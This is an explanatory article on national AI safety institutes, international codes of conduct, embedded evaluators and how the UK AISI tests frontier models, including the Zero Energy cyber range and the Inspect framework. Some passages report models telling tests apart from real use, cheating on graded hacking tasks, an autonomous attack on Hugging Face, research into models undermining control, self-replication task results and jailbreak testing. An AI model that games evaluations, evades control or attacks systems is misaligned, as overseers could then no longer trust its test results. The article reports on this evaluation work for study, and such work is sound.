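# National AI safety institutes and international codes of conduct for AI developers

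## Background: frontier AI models and the first government responses

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence models. A code of conduct for AI developers is a written set of practices that companies building such models are asked to follow and may publicly accept. Governments turned to both in the autumn of 2023. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park, England. In the same week, the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published the Hiroshima Code for organisations that develop advanced AI.

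*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have since set up bodies like Britain's, often with British help. Most of these institutes cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and most of the codes of conduct carry no penalty. Their influence therefore depends heavily on companies' goodwill and the policies of whichever government is in office.

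### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, writing software or answering a question about chemistry. Models lose frontier status as more capable ones appear. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 and is far behind the frontier now. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government in 2023, uses a slightly wider definition that also includes specialised systems whose abilities could cause harm on a similar scale.

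Developers train an AI model on data rather than writing its abilities into it line by line. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the connections between them have adjustable strengths, or weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the network huge quantities of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Over many repetitions the network forms its own internal representations of the patterns in the data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can do it.

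Developers who build software this way have no specification of what the finished product can do, so they have to find out by testing it. A test may still miss abilities that appear under other conditions, because a model's performance can improve with further training for particular tasks or with more computing power while it works on a problem.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Standard tests often overstate practical usefulness because real work is messier than test tasks. Tests could also miss a dangerous ability, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from ordinary use and to exploit loopholes in the test.

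A British result from December 2026 shows how much experts can underestimate AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), as Britain's institute is now named, had built a simulated computer network, Zero Energy, as its hardest cyberattack exercise, with stronger defences than its earlier exercises and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke through in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The institute had expected the exercise to hold "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do.

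### The dangers that governments had in view

At Bletchley, the governments said that serious harm could come from people misusing a model on purpose or from a model acting against human intentions. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

Evidence is strongest on cyberattacks. Models can find weaknesses in software and write malicious code. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use general-purpose AI. The same skills help defenders find and repair flaws, and in early 2026 Bengio and colleagues could not tell which side would gain more. In November 2026 an attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said its speed and nature suggested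 that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were still under way (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

Much of the concern about biological and chemical weapons comes from tests showing that models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their own testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. An attacker would still need materials, and Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to judge how much of an obstacle this remains.

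Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it, is the most disputed of the three. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but their evidence stopped before December 2025. By 30 November 2026 the British government was more alarmed. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI development might soon need little or no human involvement, and that systems could then improve themselves in ways people did not fully understand and might be unable to control. UK AISI had briefed him that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). These judgements concern where the technology is heading,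 so nobody can check them as directly as a count of software flaws.

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, harm may occur before they act. Public institutes that test models can help them get evidence sooner. Voluntary codes let governments ask for precautions before they know enough to write detailed laws.

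### The Bletchley Park summit

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months heads of government were discussing AI risk. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next month Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that his country would host an international summit on AI safety. He invited China despite objections from members of his own party.

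The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. It was the first of its kind, and Britain's stated purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the opening day, Britain published a declaration agreed by 28 countries and the European Union. The countries included the United States and China (James and Suleiman, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, 2023), as well as India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Kenya. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

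In the declaration, the governments accepted that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They attributed part of the risk to capabilities that "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". They said that companies developing the most powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. The governments planned to build shared scientific evidence and develop policies suited to the risks, while accepting that national approaches might differ. They also supported an international network of safety research and noted that common principles and codes of conduct could be useful.

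None of this created an enforceable duty. The governments "resolved", "affirmed" and "encouraged", and their only deadline was to meet again in 2024. The loose wording probably made it easier for the United States and China to endorse the same text. The agreement still mattered diplomatically because rival powers had acknowledged the same category of danger in writing.

On the second day, a smaller group went further. Ten countries and the EU, together with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, backed testing frontier models both before and after release. China was not among them. In the resulting statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders test models developed in their countries, and planned to share results where they could do so safely. The participants did not specify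 which models companies would hand over, how long testers would have, or what would happen if a company refused.

Britain used the same session to launch its AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had announced a week earlier. Its first task was to have a testing process ready for the next generation of models, some of which companies planned to release in 2024. The institute describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris, in London for the summit, announced that the Commerce Department would establish a US institute. Both governments have since renamed their institutes.

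### Hard law and soft law

The Bletchley Declaration is soft law, meaning agreed rules that no court enforces. Hard law creates duties that a court or regulator can enforce. Governments have used both for AI, and the instruments differ in who makes them and whom they bind.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature | Everyone within its scope | California's law on frontier models |
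| Treaty | States, by written agreement | States that ratify it | The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI |
| Standard | Usually a technical standards body | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | ISO/IEC 42001, on how organisations manage AI |
| Voluntary commitment | The companies or states that make the promise | Nobody in court, as a rule | The Seoul Commitments, which AI companies made in May 2024 |
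| Executive order | A president | Government agencies, and companies only where existing law allows | US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 |

A president can issue or revoke an executive order quickly. President Joe Biden signed one on AI two days before the Bletchley summit. He used an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

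Trump's own order on frontier models directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for working with the developers of certain "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026; Pillsbury, 2026). Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess these models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Officials finalised the framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). It is hard to judge whether that label fits while the terms are secret. Companies may find it difficult to refuse a request from a government that buys their products and regulates their exports,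 even if no law requires them to agree.

Soft and hard law can also work together. The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act.

### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- 30 October 2023: The G7 publishes the Hiroshima Code.
- 1–2 November 2023: Governments agree the Bletchley Declaration, Britain launches its institute, and the United States announces one of its own.
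- May 2024: AI companies make the Seoul Commitments at the second summit, in South Korea.
- November 2024: National institutes hold the first meeting of their International Network, in San Francisco.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI.
- February 2025: France hosts the third summit, and Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: The US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
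- July 2025: The European Commission publishes the EU Code of Practice.
- February 2026: India hosts the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- September–October 2026: The White House asks developers to withhold new models from UK AISI, whose access returns after 17 days.
- 30 November 2026: Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20 group of major economies.

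### Why codes and institutes belong together

A code sets out what developers should do, and an institute can provide tests that help show whether they did it. For example, a company might promise to check a model for dangerous cyber abilities and add safeguards before release. Without outside testing, the public has only the company's word that the checks were adequate and the safeguards work. An institute can attack the safeguards itself and run the model through an exercise like Zero Energy. The code makes the result useful, because a company can't decide from a high score on a hacking test alone whether to delay a release or add protections.

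The match is only partial, because tests of a model reveal little about whether a company reports incidents promptly or protects whistleblowers. Checking such promises takes documents, interviews or inspections. Burnham's proposal for the G20 covers both sorts of promise. He wants developers to be open about risks and quick to report incidents, and independent experts to be able to check how developers manage those risks.

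## What a national AI safety institute is

Within a year of the Bletchley summit, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). The paper compared organisations in seven jurisdictions and singled out the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three belonged to government, relied on technical specialists and concentrated on the safety of advanced AI. They were fairly small, had no powers to regulate companies and left most AI policy to other departments.

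The model for national AI safety institutes came from Britain. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to focus on the most advanced AI models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. Japan, which had led the G7 talks behind the Hiroshima Code, set up its own institute in February 2024.

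### What institutes do

Araujo and colleagues divide an institute's work into research, standards and cooperation. Evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold, are part of all three. Researchers design the tests, standards writers turn them into common procedures, and governments use the results as a shared basis for discussion.

Much of the research consists of building and running tests. By May 2024 the British institute had tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or carry out sequences of actions in ways that people might struggle to control. It had also tried to get past the models' safeguards. The institute built Inspect, a software framework that is free for anyone to use, to run such tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent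 evaluators now use it, including some in the United States.

Institutes also study how to make models safer. British researchers have worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The developer has to state its evidence and assumptions, so critics can challenge each one. Institutes support outside researchers through grants and partnerships.

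Institutes come closer to giving instructions when they work on standards. In July 2024 the US AISI published draft voluntary guidance on the misuse of powerful models. It covered which attackers developers should plan for, how to set limits on acceptable risk, and how to prevent model theft. Araujo and colleagues distinguish this kind of work, developing procedures for others to adopt, from setting standards that feed into regulation, as the EU does.

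A national AI safety institute works with companies, other governments and scientists. AISI, for example, has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and briefs policymakers on risks. Institutes also exchange methods and findings with their counterparts abroad. Technical experts from nine countries and the EU were due at the first meeting of the International Network in November 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), and the participating governments hoped to make their institutes' work compatible.

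An institute doesn't have to do all of this equally. Japan announced that its institute would do no research and development of its own and would draw on tests from partners abroad. When Araujo and colleagues wrote, only Britain had published significant work on concrete evaluations, so their account of the American and Japanese institutes was based largely on plans.

### What has changed since 2024

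By May 2026 the US institute, then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department agency that houses the institute.

CAISI's purpose has also broadened. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, joint research and best practice on commercial AI. NIST also expects the institute's agreements with companies to give officials a clear understanding of international competition in AI. An evaluation of a Chinese model can therefore inform officials about both dangers and a rival's progress.

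Araujo and colleagues thought there might be a "second wave" of institutes that would promote innovation or AI's benefits alongside safety, which might appeal more to developing countries. In *From Safety to Innovation*, Iyer likewise suggested that institutes in such countries could look very different. The exclusive focus on safety has proved the least stable part of the 2024 description. A definition that requires it would exclude bodies that run the same tests for wider reasons. State backing and technical work on advanced models are better criteria, and an institute can still meet them after changing its name.

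The table covers the organisations in the 2024 survey, with newer details for Britain and the United States. Most budget figures are from 2024 or earlier and do not show current government spending. The entries for Singapore and France draw partly on CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*.

| Body | Founding date | Host | Legal basis and powers | Budget and staff | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
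| UK AISI | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Directorate of the ministry; no regulatory powers | £100 million until 2030 (2024 figure); over 100 technical staff | Evaluations, research on safeguards and control, advice to governments |
| US AISI, later CAISI, now CAISSI | Announced November 2023 | NIST, Department of Commerce | Directives from the commerce secretary; voluntary agreements with companies | $10 million for 2024–25; about a dozen staff in 2024 | Evaluations for national security, guidance, contact with industry |
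| Japan AISI | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | No regulatory powers | | Surveys, evaluation methods, standards |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | Regulator under the EU AI Act | €46.5 million for setup | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations |
| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | June 2022; named as the country's institute in May 2024 | | | $37 million for setup in 2022 | Research on testing, safer model design and tracing AI-generated content |
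| Canada AISI | Funding announced April 2024 | | | C$50 million | Evaluations |
| France, AI Evaluation Center | July 2024 | | | | Research, new evaluations, recurring test campaigns |

### Regulators, standards bodies and intelligence agencies

Unlike a regulator, an institute of the first-wave type cannot order a company to act or punish it for refusing. If its testers find that a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, they can tell the developer and advise ministers, but they cannot stop the release. Their findings may still have legal consequences where another authority has the power to act on them.

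The boundary with standards bodies is less clear. A standards body writes specifications for other organisations to follow, usually after long consultation with industry. An institute also produces guidance, but it runs experiments on particular models and can revise its methods after each experiment. In the United States, both activities take place within NIST, which is itself a standards agency. In 2024 NIST was also running a separate programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, with its own plans to evaluate models. Some critics therefore asked whether the new institutes duplicated work that existing organisations could do.

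AI safety institutes mostly test commercial products with the developer's agreement and publish at least some of their findings, whereas intelligence agencies collect information that others want to keep secret and publish little of it. The two kinds of work can overlap in national security testing. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow tests in classified settings. Specialists from other parts of the US government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. Secrecy allows testing for dangers that officials can't discuss openly, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the testers did their job.

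### Private evaluators inside the companies

Private organisations were testing frontier models before any government had an institute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Such an evaluator may use much the same methods as an institute and employ similar people, but it has no public mandate and does not answer to a minister. An institute may also be able to draw on sensitive information from other parts of government. Companies also know that if they refuse to work with a government, it could respond with stricter rules.

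In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

In the autumn of 2026 some companies began to let private evaluators work inside their offices. Until recently, outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety research organisation Apollo Research, explains why this may be too late. A model can cause harm while only the company's own staff are using it. The danger can also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, which a test of the model alone will not reveal. Apollo pointed to an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem behind the attack arose in development,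 long before final testing.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices, where they have company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious users or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that material and then give the public their reasoned conclusions. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

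METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR could publish this finding even though it was awkward for Anthropic.

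The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal and to list important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know METR's main conclusions and roughly what is missing, but must take much of the reasoning on trust.

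OpenAI followed on 16 November with four "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms vary between assessors. Apollo has six people working inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to align and control them, and whether training encourages this. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work.

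Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published its terms in more detail. Its pilot runs for six weeks from early December and concerns the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the laboratory describes the conditions:

- Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' unedited written reasoning.
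- OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests the company refused.
- Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for the removal of non-public information.
- Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version.

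The restriction on internal models is serious because Apollo's argument for embedded evaluators is based partly on dangers that arise before release. The public will not learn what Transluce finds in those models, though the board committee will.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,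 welcomed the choice of partners but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. Transluce's announcement also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Evaluators may also depend financially on the companies they test. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A state institute already has public funding, so it does not need income from the companies it tests, but it still relies on them for access.

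### Hard cases

The EU AI Office does much of what an institute does. It has an AI safety unit, treats the evaluation of general-purpose models as a core activity and represents the EU in the International Network. It is also a regulator with powers under the EU AI Act, so it falls outside the first-wave model. The EU appears to have put the work of an institute inside a regulator. Testing and enforcement can therefore belong to the same organisation, so governments that separated them did so by choice.

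China's AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing Chinese research organisations, presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the national institutes, but it is unclear whether it counts as one. Araujo and colleagues had similar doubts in 2024 about an earlier group, the Chinese AI Safety Network. They found little government involvement and no website in Chinese, and they could not tell whether the network had contributed to the projects it listed or whether its members would have done the work anyway. A coalition can give foreign institutes a point of contact, but to count as an institute itself, it would also need state backing and a testing programme that went beyond its members' separate projects.

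India has a hub-and-spoke institute, in which a central body coordinates work at universities and other research organisations. Using existing teams avoids the cost of building one large laboratory, but a company may hesitate to share an unreleased model with many separate organisations. Before the institute's creation, participants in the Indian debate gave much attention to AI in health, education and agriculture, while accepting that safety mattered. The institute therefore meets the definition only to the extent that its partners study advanced models as well as particular applications.

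France also formed its institute from existing organisations. Its AI Evaluation Center, created in July 2024, brought together Inria, the national computer science institute, and LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory, to develop new evaluations, provide the technical facilities for them and run regular test campaigns. INESIA, the institute France announced in early 2025, groups these two organisations with other state bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency. INESIA qualifies as a national AI safety institute because it is a state body and its members do technical work, although most of its capacity belongs to those members.

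In May 2024, Singapore designated a single existing organisation, the almost two-year-old Digital Trust Centre, as its AI safety institute. Araujo and colleagues did not have enough information to judge whether the centre's work had really changed. The same caution applies to any government that renames an office, because building a testing team takes longer than changing a title.

Australia announced its institute in November 2025, two years after the Bletchley summit, and based it in the industry department. On paper it is the easiest of these cases to classify, because it is a government unit with a technical remit, separate from the regulators it advises. It is too new to judge how much testing it can do.

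### Should an institute have enforcement powers?

Supporters of the first-wave design argue that companies will be more open with testers who cannot punish them. Developers often give the US institute versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which they might hesitate to do if the results could lead directly to a fine. But companies may cooperate because they fear regulation. Araujo and colleagues themselves suggest that firms shared their models partly because they might otherwise face stronger enforcement. If so, companies would cooperate less once they stopped believing that a law might follow.

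Another argument for keeping an institute separate from a regulator is speed. A body that penalizes companies needs procedures to ensure that it treats them fairly, and these take time. A small technical team can change its tests as soon as a new model appears. But a regulator can give its testers their own unit, as the EU has done, and leave the formal procedures to other staff.

The strongest evidence comes from recruitment. The US institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models with human feedback, and the British institute, AISI, hired Geoffrey Irving, a leading safety researcher. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although it pays less than private companies do. It attributes its appeal to generous computing resources, early access to leading models and a structure that lets it operate like a startup. None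 of these advantages strictly depends on a lack of legal power, so a government could try to offer them at a regulator too.

The main objection to a powerless institute is that it depends on others. Iyer notes that institutes need good relations with AI companies to test their models, which makes impartiality harder. Testers who expect to need access to a company's next model have a reason to judge the current one leniently. Institutes can also lose access for political reasons, as happened in Britain for 17 days in autumn 2026.

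Safety institutes can do some important work without anyone's permission. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can test them. AISI compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models and found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. METR has also tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' help. Testing open models has limits, however, because the most capable models are closed, and the dangers that governments most want to anticipate will usually appear in those models first.

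Critics also find the institutes' remit too narrow. Concentrating on catastrophic misuse and loss of control can leave out national competitiveness, as well as bias and unfair treatment, which already affect people. Defenders answer that other agencies can handle those subjects, and that a small staff would achieve less if it tried to cover everything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri take a middle position on Britain's institute. They want it to help set the requirements for private testing firms to work on critical infrastructure, which would require ministers to widen its mandate. But they warn against making it a research funder or putting it in charge of introducing AI across the public sector, because its technical staff are its most valuable asset and easy to overstretch.

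Most arguments for an institute without regulatory powers are arguments for separating testing from enforcement. A government could accept all of them and still give a separate regulator the right to demand access to a model or delay its release. The institute would keep its specialists and its working relationship with companies, and a developer that refused to cooperate would have to deal with the regulator.

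## How an institute tests a model and what the results show

An institute without legal powers has little to rely on except its evidence, so its influence depends on how well it tests. Zero Energy, the simulated company network that two OpenAI models broke into, is a useful evaluation to study in full because AISI has described how it built the test and what went wrong.

### From a risk to a published result

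Testers start with a possible harm and work back to the skills it would require. The main areas in AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* are cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous work, loss of control, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society. Zero Energy falls under cyberattacks and tests whether an attacker could give a model a general goal, such as getting into a company's network, and leave it to do the rest.

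The next step is to build tasks that need those skills. The simplest hacking test is a "capture the flag" puzzle, in which the solver exploits a weakness to find hidden text. AISI at first adapted public puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that it then moved towards its own larger exercises because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. These exercises are cyber ranges, practice networks in which a model must plan an attack, carry out many steps in order and recover when something fails.

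The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range, has about 20 machines and a planted attack route of 32 steps. Zero Energy has no planted route and imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

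A language model by itself only produces text. To act on a network it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to tools and returns the results. AISI released Inspect, its framework for running tests, before the Seoul summit of May 2024, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts:

- The dataset contains the tasks, often with the correct answers.
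- The solver controls how the model works on each task. It may put a single question to the model or let it use a command line for hours.
- The scorer grades the result by comparing it with the answer, running an automatic check or asking another model to judge it.

Testers can confine the model's commands to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so that a practice attack does not reach real machines. Inspect also logs the model's messages and actions for people to read afterwards. Because the parts are separate, testers can reuse the same tasks on a new model, and another institute can repeat the test under similar conditions.

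The scaffold can change the result considerably. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a leading model and, without changing the model itself, raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. AISI's best scaffold also used about 13% as many tokens as an unimproved one to reach a 25% success rate. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and developers usually charge by the token.

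Testers must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. AISI switched them off for Zero Energy because a model that is able to attack may still refuse to. To test the safeguards themselves, AISI's staff pose as attackers and look for a jailbreak, a way to get the model to break its developer's rules.

A model can respond differently each time it attempts the same task, so testers repeat the attempt. AISI gave each of the two successful OpenAI models 12 runs at Zero Energy, although a technical fault cut one of GPT-6 Astra's runs short. For most results in the *Trends Report*, AISI ran each task ten times.

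Grading is fairly simple in a cyber range, where the model either reaches the target or does not. Written answers are harder to grade. AISI uses other models to score laboratory instructions from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means the instructions lack something essential. To check the scores, the institute had some of the instructions tried in a real laboratory.

Automatic grading can also reward cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, examined 1,518 records of models attempting 23 hacking tasks. When they were not told to avoid cheating, the 22 models cheated in 37.1% of the attempts they passed, for example by searching the web for a published solution. Their average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts succeeded without cheating. An explicit ban and the threat of failure reduced the cheating but did not end it. NIST had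 earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from a widely used set of hacking puzzles, but that percentage is based on all logs, including those of failed attempts. Models could not look up answers in Zero Energy because it had no internet connection, but testers still need to read the logs before they trust a score.

A model's score is easier to interpret alongside human scores. AISI put its biology and chemistry questions to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38% and 48% respectively. For cyber tasks it relies more on estimates, such as its figure of about 20 hours for a human expert to complete The Last Ones. Timing experts on the range would provide stronger evidence. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the Zero Energy network took five months to build. Some press coverage compared the model's five hours with those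 five months of human work, but build time doesn't show how quickly a human attacker could break in.

Finally, the institute reports what it found. AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that for its first two years it shared its results mainly with government and AI companies. Even the full report did not label the models or companies in its results, and it left out details of the most dangerous tasks. AISI was more open about Zero Energy. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, before OpenAI released the model, and published the results under the model's name on 1 December.

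### What a success rate means

Suppose that a model solves a task in three of ten attempts. The best single estimate of its success rate is 30%, but ten attempts leave a lot to luck. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible rates. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. One common method is the Wilson interval:

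$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Three successes in ten attempts give an interval of roughly 11% to 60%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts the observed rate is the same, but the interval shrinks to roughly 22% to 40%.

Such wide intervals make it hard to rank models. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and a later version in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The interval for six successes is about 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for three. If both versions had the same success rate, near 45%, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The later version also completed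 a second range that no earlier model had solved, so it probably was better, but the results on The Last Ones do not establish this.

A few attempts can be enough to show that a capability exists, because one genuine success shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes. A verdict should distinguish this from the claim that the model is reliable, which one success does not establish.

A low success rate can still matter to an attacker who can keep trying. If a model solves a task in 5% of independent attempts, it has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰). AISI estimates that a full-length run on one of its ranges costs about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, so 20 runs would cost about $920.

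The calculation depends on the attempts being independent. A model that lacks some essential knowledge may fail for the same reason every time. A real company might also notice the first attack and block the rest. But when failed attempts take little effort and are hard to detect, a 5% success rate doesn't show that a model is safe.

For averages across many tasks, AISI calculates the uncertainty differently. It works out the model's success rate on each task, then divides the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks to get the standard error. If the rates on 70 tasks had a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error would be 0.4/√70, or about 0.048, and the 95% interval would extend about nine percentage points either side of the average. This method treats every task as independent, so it understates the uncertainty if many tasks depend on the same skill.

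### What AISI has found

By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models. The results in the *Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, show that performance was rising quickly.

| Area | What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Average success on tasks for someone early in a security career | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
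| Software | Success on tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Biology | Score on open-ended questions, compared with experts | About 40% lower in 2022 | About 60% higher in 2025 |
| Self-replication | Success on 11 simplified tasks a model might need to copy itself | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% by summer 2025 |

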